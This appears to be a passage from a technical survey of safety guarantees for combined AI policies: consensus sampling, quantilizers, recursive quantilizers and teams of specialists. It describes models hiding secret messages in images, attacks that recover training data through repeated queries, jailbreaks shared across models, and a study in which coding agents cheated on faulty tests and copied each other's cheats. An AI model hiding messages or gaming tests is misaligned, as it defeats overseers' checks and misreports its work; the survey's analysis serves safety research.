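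At the 99th percentile, the method's bound is 0.004 instead of 11.6. The two numbers are not comparable because the smaller one limits ratios of the adjusted probabilities. Converting it to a limit on ordinary probabilities requires multiplying by another factor that depends on the prompt. The extraction results are therefore better evidence for the method than the size of its bound is.

### How near access-free models can still copy

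*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* proves that the minimum rule can reproduce training data word for word. The proof uses a training method that stores every work under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. Given such a description, the model that saw the work returns it with certainty, while the other model gives it a tiny positive probability. The minimum is zero for every other output, so rescaling makes the combined model return the work every time.

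This is consistent with Vyas and colleagues' theorem, because their limit depends on the prompt and is very large for this one. The same failure occurs when the formatting assistants veto everything except deletion. A developer who reports the limit only for typical prompts would miss this failure.

A fixed limit for every prompt isn't enough either, because a user can query the model many times. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* constructs a model that responds to prompt number j with a coin toss slightly biased toward the j-th bit of the training data. The safe reference is a fair coin. With a max-divergence limit of 0.01 bits, the biased coin can match the stored bit 50.35% of the time. A user who sends the same prompt about 110,000 times can identify the bit with 99% confidence, and can recover the entire dataset by repeating this for each bit.

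These models are artificial, but the same paper reviews an experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that had a similar result. They attacked a protected image model by querying it repeatedly and keeping the image closest to a target. Compared with a single query, this raised the chance of infringement from 0.4% to 13.6% when the prompt was the target's original caption, and from 8.5% to 77.4% when the prompts were optimized. Their implementation fixed the share of accepted samples instead of the threshold, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

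Other critics reject the legal argument. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that a defendant can't excuse copying a text by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Elkin-Koren and colleagues note that the method fails when a protected passage appears in many documents, because both halves of the data may then contain it. This second objection applies to any rule that relies on agreement between the parts, because such rules protect only against faults the parts don't share.

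### Consensus sampling

The minimum rule becomes dangerous when it rescales a small overlap. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, replace the rescaling with a limited number of sampling attempts. They were concerned about harms that no inspection of the output can detect, such as secret messages that a model hides in ordinary-looking images. Such a model gives the altered image a much higher probability than other models do, so comparing the probabilities can reveal the alteration.

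The method takes k policies, a number s of them that the developer hopes are safe, and a maximum number of attempts R. It doesn't need to know which policies are safe. It works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k policies at random and sample an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability of y under every policy. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.
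3. After a rejection, return to step 1. After R rejections, abstain.

To see why this limits risk, let f(y) be the average of all k probabilities and g(y) the average of the s smallest. In any one attempt, the method draws y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it returns y with probability g(y). There are at most R attempts, so the total probability of returning y satisfies:

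P(y) ≤ R g(y)

The average of the s smallest values is no larger than the average of any other s values. So for any fixed group of s policies, g(y) is at most the group's average probability for y. We can sum this inequality over all the outputs in a harmful set U, taking the group to be the s policies least likely to produce U. The risk is then at most R times the average risk of those s policies. Nobody has to define U in advance, and the remaining policies can behave in any way.

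The same argument limits departure from a base policy. If every part has a max-divergence of at most D from π0, then g(y) is at most e^D π0(y), which gives:

P(y) ≤ R e^D π0(y)

Only s of the parts need to meet the limit, which is that they make no output more than e^D times as likely as the base policy does. If abstaining has zero loss, the combined policy's expected loss with R attempts is also at most R e^D times the base policy's. For example, with four attempts and parts that at most double the probability of any output, the factor is 4 × 2 = 8.

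KL budgets carry over less usefully. A policy with a budget of 0.31 nats can cause a one-in-a-billion event 2% of the time, so with four attempts the rule guarantees only that the event's probability is at most 8%.

### Choosing s and R

With s = k, the method accepts every draw, so it is the same as the mixture. With s = 1, it accepts outputs in proportion to their minimum probability, like the rule of Vyas and colleagues. In the example with tabs, spaces and deletion, each assistant gives the other's format zero probability, so with s = 1 the method can accept only deletion. Each attempt draws deletion one time in a billion. With 100 attempts, the method deletes the file with probability one in ten million and otherwise abstains, whereas the minimum rule always deletes it.

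Abstention doesn't remove a fault that the combined policies share. With s = 1 and one attempt, the method combines the two coding assistants into a policy that deletes the test 16% of the time and abstains 36% of the time. With four attempts, it abstains less than 2% of the time but deletes the test 25% of the time. This is well within the guaranteed limit of 64%, but higher than either assistant's rate. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about language models, noting that the other models would block a hidden trigger planted in one, but that some jailbreak prompts work on many models at once.

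The table shows how s affects the results of consensus sampling with four attempts, using the ten independent quantilizers from the earlier example. Each quantilizer accepts half of the base policy's outputs, and their full product has a cost factor of 1,024.

| s | Can return outputs that pass | Abstains | Largest cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All ten filters | 99% | 8.0 |
| 6 | At least five filters | 12% | 4.3 |
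| 10 | At least one filter | Never | 2.0 |

If a developer is sure that every part meets its max-divergence limit, the mixture is therefore the safest choice by this measure, and it never abstains. Consensus sampling is useful when some parts may break their limits, or when the developer wants outputs that several parts support. However, its bound can be looser by a factor of up to R, and it sometimes abstains. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for the given policies and s, no other rule can reduce both the abstention rate and the worst-case risk factor.

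They tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources. Two were ordinary copies of the same image model, and the third used that model to hide a fictitious card number in each image. They set s to 2. The mixture never abstains, and its unsafe rate was 33% because one of the three sources is unsafe by design. Consensus sampling returned no unsafe image at any setting, and it abstained less often as R rose.

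| Attempts allowed (R) | Abstention rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 20% to 56% |
| 2 | 23% | 10% to 42% |
| 3 | 10% | 2% to 27% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% to 12% | With only 30 prompts, the results can't exclude an unsafe rate of up to 12% for consensus sampling. The two ordinary sources also overlap completely because they are the same model, which makes this an easy case for avoiding abstention.

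### Overlap on long outputs and leakage over many queries

The probability of abstaining is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is now the sum of g(y) over all outputs. Kalai and colleagues bound this probability when a majority of the policies are safe. With three policies, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1. Guaranteeing an abstention rate below 10% then takes 22 attempts, which raises the risk limit to 22 times the average risk of the safe policies. Without a safe majority, unsafe policies can force the method to abstain by giving zero probability to everything the others produce.

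Overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the output. The minimum of two probabilities is never larger than their geometric mean, and the two coding assistants' geometric means add up to 0.88 for one test. For 100 unrelated tests, the overlap is therefore at most 0.88¹⁰⁰, or about three in a million. Consensus sampling on all 100 decisions together, with s = 1, would usually need hundreds of thousands of attempts to return anything. Applying it to each decision separately would raise the overlap, but each decision would then have its own factor of R, and these could multiply to R¹⁰⁰.

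Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. They expect the method to work better for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas. For longer outputs, they suggest steering all the models toward one canonical distribution. That distribution could come from a small trusted model that writes the response using short hints from larger models, or from the same small model restricted to valid responses. A shared base policy could serve the same purpose if each policy in the combination follows it for the whole response with some probability λ. Z is then at least λ however long the response is, although many of the accepted responses may be ordinary base-policy responses.

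The limit also applies to only one response at a time. Kalai and colleagues show that consensus sampling is equivalent to drawing R outputs from the average of any s chosen policies, then using a procedure that depends on the other policies to select one output or none. Unsafe policies can therefore influence only a choice among R + 1 options, which conveys at most log2(R + 1) bits. With four attempts (R = 4), that is 2.3 bits per response. Each card number in the image experiment was 67 bits long, so 29 responses could in principle reveal one.

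### Replacing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an output. It begins with the same R attempts. If all of them fail, it keeps up to s of the rejected candidates, choosing those that had the highest chances of acceptance. For each one, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the policies give it, then returns the candidate with the largest sum. The paper reports better safety and usefulness than consensus sampling, at a similar speed.

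Its risk limit has an extra term:

P(U) ≤ R μ(U) + (1 − Z)^R ρ(U)

Here μ(U) is the average risk of the safe policies and ρ(U) is the probability that the forced choice is harmful. The proof treats the extra term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows. But the paper's stated safety property limits R to the number of policies. With three policies and Z = 0.1, three attempts all fail 73% of the time, so the extra term can dominate.

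The forced choice can favor a malicious policy. Suppose two safe policies have no outputs in common and a third always returns the same harmful output, which neither safe policy produces. With s = 2 and R = 2, both attempts fail and both candidates reach the final comparison. The malicious policy gives the harmful output a probability of 1, while a safe policy that spreads its probability over many outputs gives each one a tiny probability. The method therefore returns the harmful output whenever it is one of the two candidates, which happens 56% of the time. A mixture would return it 33% of the time, and consensus sampling would always abstain. The same paper adds a feedback step that excludes suspect policies from later, similar tasks, but someone must first recognize that an output was harmful.

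When the parts share a trusted base policy, there is a safer way to avoid abstention: after R rejections, sample from the base policy. If at least s parts have a max-divergence of at most D, this adds at most π0(y) to the probability of any output y:

P(y) ≤ (R e^D + 1) π0(y)

The limit holds no matter how little the parts overlap. In the example with tabs, spaces and deletion, with s = 1 and four attempts, the combined policy almost always falls back on the base policy, and the probability that it deletes the file is about five in a billion. It would also fall back almost every time for long responses with little overlap, so the user would stay safe but get little benefit from the specialists.

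## Proposals to build a mildly optimizing system from bounded parts

Consensus sampling and similar rules combine several policies to produce one output. Some researchers want to go further and build a whole mildly optimizing system from parts that are each limited in some way. One proposal applies quantilization repeatedly to get better and better question-answering systems, and another joins narrow specialists into a team.

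### Recursive quantilizers

A quantilizer needs a utility function to rank its options and a base policy that rarely causes a catastrophe. People may be unable to specify either one well. In an online post, alignment researcher Abram Demski suggested using quantilizers to choose both. Demski later formalized the idea in *Learning Normativity* (2020) and revised the model a few weeks afterward in *Recursive Quantilizers II*.

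In the revised version, the options are whole question-answering systems. Such a system answers ordinary questions, but people can also ask it how to score other question-answering systems, or which distribution of them is safe to sample from. The procedure has three steps:

1. People supply a safe distribution over systems and a scoring rule based on their feedback. A quantilizer uses these to select systems.
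2. Two of the selected systems are drawn independently. One supplies a new scoring rule, and the other supplies a new safe distribution.
3. A quantilizer uses these answers to select new systems. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until another round changes nothing.

To make this practical, a model learns to imitate the distribution of selected systems after each round. Because the draws are independent, no system scores itself. The first round uses human feedback literally, while systems in later rounds can interpret it more sensibly, for example by identifying a mistaken correction.

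*Learning Normativity* explains that in the first formal model, harmful systems in the first generation could select innocent-looking successors with hidden flaws and then disappear, leaving nothing for later feedback to remove. In the revised model, people also label systems and their reasoning steps as good or bad, and the systems learn to apply the same standards to each other.

### How risk accumulates

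Demski doubts that quantilizers are the right foundation for this. If a catastrophe has probability c under the safe distribution, a q-quantilizer raises that probability to at most c/q. The procedure quantilizes repeatedly, so the bound may eventually exceed 1 and no longer limit the risk.

A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Call a system sound if the scoring rule and safe distribution it recommends are good enough for the c/q limit to hold in the next round. Each new system depends on two earlier ones, and if either is unsound, there is no guarantee. Let b_t be the probability that a system selected in round t is unsound. Then:

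b_(t+1) ≤ 2b_t + c/q

If the human inputs are sound, the limit after n rounds is (2^n − 1)c/q. If c is one in a million and q is 10%, the limit is about 1% after 10 rounds and more than 100% after 17. It roughly doubles with each round because the number of ancestors doubles, so a system from round 10 depends on 512 selections in round 1.

Demski hopes that each round will produce systems that are better at recognizing catastrophes, so that the risk added per round shrinks fast enough for the total to stay small. In this model that isn't sufficient, because the first round's errors keep multiplying even if later rounds add none. Later rounds also have to correct earlier errors. Suppose an unsound input spoils the next selection with probability g instead of always. The first term becomes 2g·b_t, and if g is less than ½, the total never exceeds (c/q)/(1 − 2g). With g = ¼, the risk stays below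 twice that of a single round, however many rounds are run. This is one way to formalize what Demski calls a basin of attraction, a region in which errors shrink. But Demski points out that nothing in the procedure guarantees correction, since a bad enough scoring rule or safe distribution leads to a bad result.

Another worry is that c may be larger than q. Among randomly chosen systems, those with consistent but wrong values may be about as common as those with the right values, or more common. Suppose one system in a billion is good enough and ten in a billion are capable but catastrophic. Finding a good one then requires q to be about one in a billion, which makes c/q about 10.

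One of several repairs proposed in the discussion of the post is to sample small modifications of the current system, so that only harmful modifications have to be rare. But "small" is hard to define. A slight change to the parameters could reverse the scoring rule, so the size of a modification should be measured by how much it changes the system's answers. Even then, a system could keep its own scoring rule while preferring successors that reverse it. Each change is also measured from the previous round, so small changes can add up to a large one, as with stacked budgets.

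A second repair requires every round to be an improvement, perhaps in several respects at once, so the process ends naturally when the system can't find another improvement. But each requirement acts as another filter and can raise the cost factor, as in a product of quantilizers.

A third fix requires each round to have half the previous round's chance of catastrophe, as judged by earlier systems. If each system has one predecessor, the total risk is less than twice the first round's. If each system has two predecessors and nothing corrects the errors, the first round's errors still double every round. One bad risk estimate could also make the scheme fail.

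### Quantilizing relative to the initial distribution

A comment in another online discussion suggests that systems built by recursion or amplification should keep track of the initial distribution and quantilize relative to it. If the earlier rounds improve only the scoring rule, and every round draws its candidates from the original safe distribution, then the last step is a q-quantilizer of that distribution, whatever the scoring rule. Averaging over the possible scoring rules gives a mixture of q-quantilizers, which keeps the cost factor of 1/q. In the example above, the risk is at most one in 100,000 after any number of rounds, even if the scoring rule came from an unsound system.

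The guarantee covers only the system selected at the end, so it doesn't cover harm from running the intermediate systems. *Learning Normativity* warns that a harmful program might exploit a flaw as soon as it runs, however improbable the program was. The restriction also limits recursion, which can improve the system's judgment about candidates but still needs the original distribution to produce good ones with a probability of about q.

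### Teams of specialists

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, instead limits what each part knows. He assumes that AI systems can already improve other AI systems. Developers would use them to produce the smallest system, measured by minimum description length (MDL), that can still learn in general and would contain little knowledge of the world. Developers would then teach copies of this learner narrow subjects, restart each copy from a saved state for every task so that it can't accumulate information, and connect the specialists.

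His main example is an engineering system. A chat program discusses requirements with the user, and another program turns them into a formal specification. Design generators propose solutions, and evaluators test them in simulation. A curator stores the best designs in a catalog that the generators can reuse. The design components don't need any information about the users.

Drexler's report has no base policy or divergence bound, so it doesn't limit how far the combined system could depart from safe behavior. He warns that safe components can form a risky system and that the techniques "cannot ensure safety" by themselves. He also asks which safeguards fail independently and which share failure modes. Three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time will all fail together one time in a million if they are independent, but 1% of the time if they have the same weakness. More recently, Drexler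 has argued for "open agencies" as an alternative to single opaque agents. In an open agency, people guide AI systems that do the planning and implementation.

### The shared argument

The hope that bounded parts will make a safe whole rests on an argument with four premises. Neither Demski nor Drexler states it in this form, but a developer who merges specialists with KL budgets needs something like it:

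1. Each part stays within a bound of a safe base policy.
2. The combination rule keeps the bound.
3. The base policy is safe for joint behavior as well as for single actions.
4. Harm does not come from correlation between the parts.

If all of these are true, the system should be nearly as safe as its base policy.

The bound on each part is often weaker than it looks. Specialists trained with a KL penalty usually stay within their KL budget only on average, over the states they visit when acting alone. Recursive quantilizers lose their bound after the first round because the next safe distribution is whatever a selected system recommends. The best solution is to use a method that guarantees the bound by construction. For example, best-of-n sampling can't make any output more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy, even if the scoring is terrible, so the developer doesn't have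 to trust the training.

A mixture of policies keeps a max-divergence limit, but a product may not. In a team, though, each part usually makes its own decision, so the probability ratios multiply, as they do when one agent quantilizes many decisions separately. The developer can account for this by setting a limit for the whole team and dividing it among the parts. If a team of ten may increase probabilities by at most a factor of 8, split equally, each part can increase them by at most 23%, which allows only very mild optimization.

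### A base policy for many copies

A base policy that is harmless in one copy can be harmful in many. Suppose a coding assistant downloads a package from a small public server in 1% of its decisions, just as the people it imitates do. If 100,000 copies act at once, the server gets about 1,000 requests and may go down. Every copy has zero KL divergence from the base policy, so no KL budget would prevent this. In Taylor's stock-trading example, too, all the harm comes from a pattern of individually ordinary trades.

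Demski raises a version of this problem for recursive quantilizers. Drawing once from a distribution might be safe, with mediocre results at worst. But when thousands of draws supply the scoring rules and distributions for later draws, one poor choice can affect everything that follows.

Developers could instead use a base policy for the whole team, either by collecting records of people working together or by running many copies of the base model in a test environment. If the joint behavior turns out to be safe, Taylor's guarantee applies to the team's joint decisions. But records of whole teams are much scarcer than records of individuals, and a thousand test runs would probably miss a joint failure that occurs once in a million runs.

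### Correlation between parts

Let P be the joint distribution of the actions of k parts, and let Pi be the distribution of part i's actions by themselves. For the base policy, take k copies that act independently. The ratio of P to the base policy equals the ratio of P to the product of the Pi, multiplied by the ratio of that product to the base policy. Taking logs and averaging over P gives:

KL(P ‖ π0 × … × π0) = Σi KL(Pi ‖ π0) + KL(P ‖ P1 × … × Pk)

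The last term is the total correlation. It is zero only if the parts act independently, and tests of individual parts can't detect it.

For example, suppose 100 agents each manage one server, and the base policy restarts a server in 1% of hours. Each agent also restarts its server in 1% of hours, so individually it matches the base policy exactly, but all the agents restart their servers in the same hours. All 100 servers are therefore down together in 1% of hours. With 100 independent copies of the base policy, the probability of this in any given hour would be 10⁻²⁰⁰. The joint KL divergence is 5.5 nats, all of it total correlation, and the max-divergence is 456 nats.

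A per-state limit helps here if the state includes everything the agent can see. Suppose the agents restart together because they all receive the same message. After that message, each agent restarts with certainty, while the base policy restarts with probability 1%. That is a divergence of 4.6 nats, which a tight limit would rule out. The limit wouldn't help if the base policy reacts to the message in the same way.

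Recent experiments with AI agents suggest that such reactions can be strong. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code failed, and instructed them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted in a shared record.

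Part of this difference comes from the instructions. Team members were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and when Vaid added that sentence for agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. A better comparison changes only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
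| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Cheating also spread without being labeled as accepted. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

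The models' weights never changed, and Vaid didn't measure their divergence from a base model, so the results don't contradict a per-state bound. They do show that a low rate of cheating when agents work alone is weak evidence of how they will behave in states that arise only when they work with others. An average budget leaves room for this difference because it doesn't limit divergence in each state. Vaid recommends evaluating agents while they can see each other's graded work.

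The effect isn't universal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The setting also made cheating unusually tempting, because no honest solution could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

These experiments are also relevant to Drexler's design. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This supports restarting specialists from a saved state. The catalog of earlier designs is more worrying because it is a shared record of accepted work. If an evaluator accepts a design that exploits an error in the simulation, every generator can copy it.

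Review before sharing would help only partly. An AI reviewer in Vaid's study approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. With one cheater in an unlabeled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Once the cheat had been labeled as accepted in the record, 82% cheated despite a warning.

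### The limit on usefulness

Even if all four premises are true, a divergence bound limits what the system can do. Suppose the base policy accomplishes some task with probability p. A system with a max-divergence of D makes each successful output at most e^D times as likely, so its success rate is at most e^D p. If the system always succeeds, then:

D ≥ ln(1/p)

This is true however the system is assembled and however tightly its parts are bounded. If each part is allowed only a small divergence from the base policy, but the whole reliably does something the base policy almost never does, then combining the parts must have produced a large divergence. Drawing from the base policy until an output passes a perfect test attains the limit, with a max-divergence of exactly ln(1/p).

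The guarantee on harm weakens accordingly. Suppose the base policy accomplishes a task with probability p and causes a catastrophe with probability c. For a system that always accomplishes the task, the tightest upper bound on the probability of catastrophe is c/p. If p is one in a million, this bound is a million times the base policy's risk. The bound is therefore informative only when p is much larger than c. When it is uninformative, the system may still be safe, but its developers would need other evidence.

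A long task can require a large divergence from the base policy even when every step is easy. If a task has 100 independent steps and the base policy gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts. A system that always completes the task has a max-divergence from the base policy of at least 10.5 nats, although each step needs only 0.105. The guarantee then allows a 38,000-fold increase in expected harm, unless harm adds up over the steps, in which case Taylor's result lowers the factor to 1.11.

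The most promising way around the limit is a better base policy. Random motor commands would almost never get a robot to make coffee, so a quantilizer over them would need a tiny q. If people operating the robot by remote control succeed half the time, a quantilizer that imitates the best quarter of their attempts could be reliable, and its expected harm would be at most 4 times theirs.

### Quantilizers and bits of output

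A similar calculation is the basis for one forum argument that quantilizers are a failure. According to that argument, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does about as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only n bits, up to a constant number of extra bits. Here n = log2(1/q), which is the quantilizer's max-divergence in bits. A cost factor (1/q) of a million corresponds to about 20 bits.

The argument that quantilizing is equivalent to restricting an AI's output goes in both directions. If strategies are random programs, a particular n-bit program has probability roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well as the best program of that length. Conversely, if a pseudorandom generator produces a fixed list of strategies, at least one of the first k·2ⁿ entries, for some small k, is almost certainly in the top 2⁻ⁿ of all strategies, and an optimizer can specify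 its position in about n bits. Researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory, so on this view quantilizers add nothing.

The main objection is that the argument assumes a base policy of random programs. A quantilizer's guarantee is only as good as its base policy, and nobody claims that random programs are safe. If the base policy imitates people, a quantilizer with q = ¼ corresponds to an optimizer whose two bits of output can only choose among four samples of human behavior. This is best-of-4 sampling, which makes no action more than four times as likely as under the base policy, so the comparison supports the guarantee. That bound would not hold if the two bits could instead open or close a valve.

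The equivalence is also about performance, and systems that perform equally well can work differently inside. A powerful optimizer might affect the world by means other than its official output, such as disturbing the memory of the computer it runs on. A procedure that only draws and ranks samples seems less likely to do this, although that depends on how the samples and scores are produced.

### When quantilization helps

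Carey asks which kinds of error in the proxy reward make quantilization the right choice. As before, the omitted reward averages at least −k under the base policy. The policy with the best worst-case guarantee depends on what the proxy can leave out:

| Omitted from the proxy reward | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Harms of any size, but no benefits | Quantilizing, with a suitable q |
| Harms up to a known size, and benefits of any size | Optimizing fully or imitating the base policy |
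| Harms and benefits of any size | Imitating the base policy |

If harms have a known maximum, any policy loses at most that much, so the agent might as well choose the action with the highest proxy reward. Imitation is better if k is small enough and optimizing gains little.

Even when the proxy omits only harms, the best q depends on how much there is to gain. Suppose the proxy reward is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy. A quantilizer's average proxy reward is 1 − q/2, and its omitted harm is at most k/q, so its guaranteed performance is:

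1 − q/2 − k/q

The guarantee is highest at q = √(2k). For k = 0.01, the best q is 14%, which guarantees 0.86, compared with 0.49 for plain imitation (q = 1). Imitation is the best choice if k is 0.5 or more. It is also better when the proxy barely distinguishes between actions, because optimizing would then add risk for almost no gain.

Carey concludes that a real task suits quantilization if it meets four conditions. Doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator must be enough. Everything important must appear in either the proxy reward or the demonstrations. The system must not make rare but enormous benefits that the proxy omits less frequent. And the proxy reward must rise steeply enough among fairly common actions to justify departing from imitation.

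Carey thinks fully general, autonomous tasks probably fail these conditions, because an action's distant effects could be hugely good or bad. Carey leaves open whether useful narrower tasks meet them. The condition on demonstrations is especially hard for an assembled system to meet. Records of people working alone leave out problems that arise only when many agents work together, so the demonstrations would have to come from teams.
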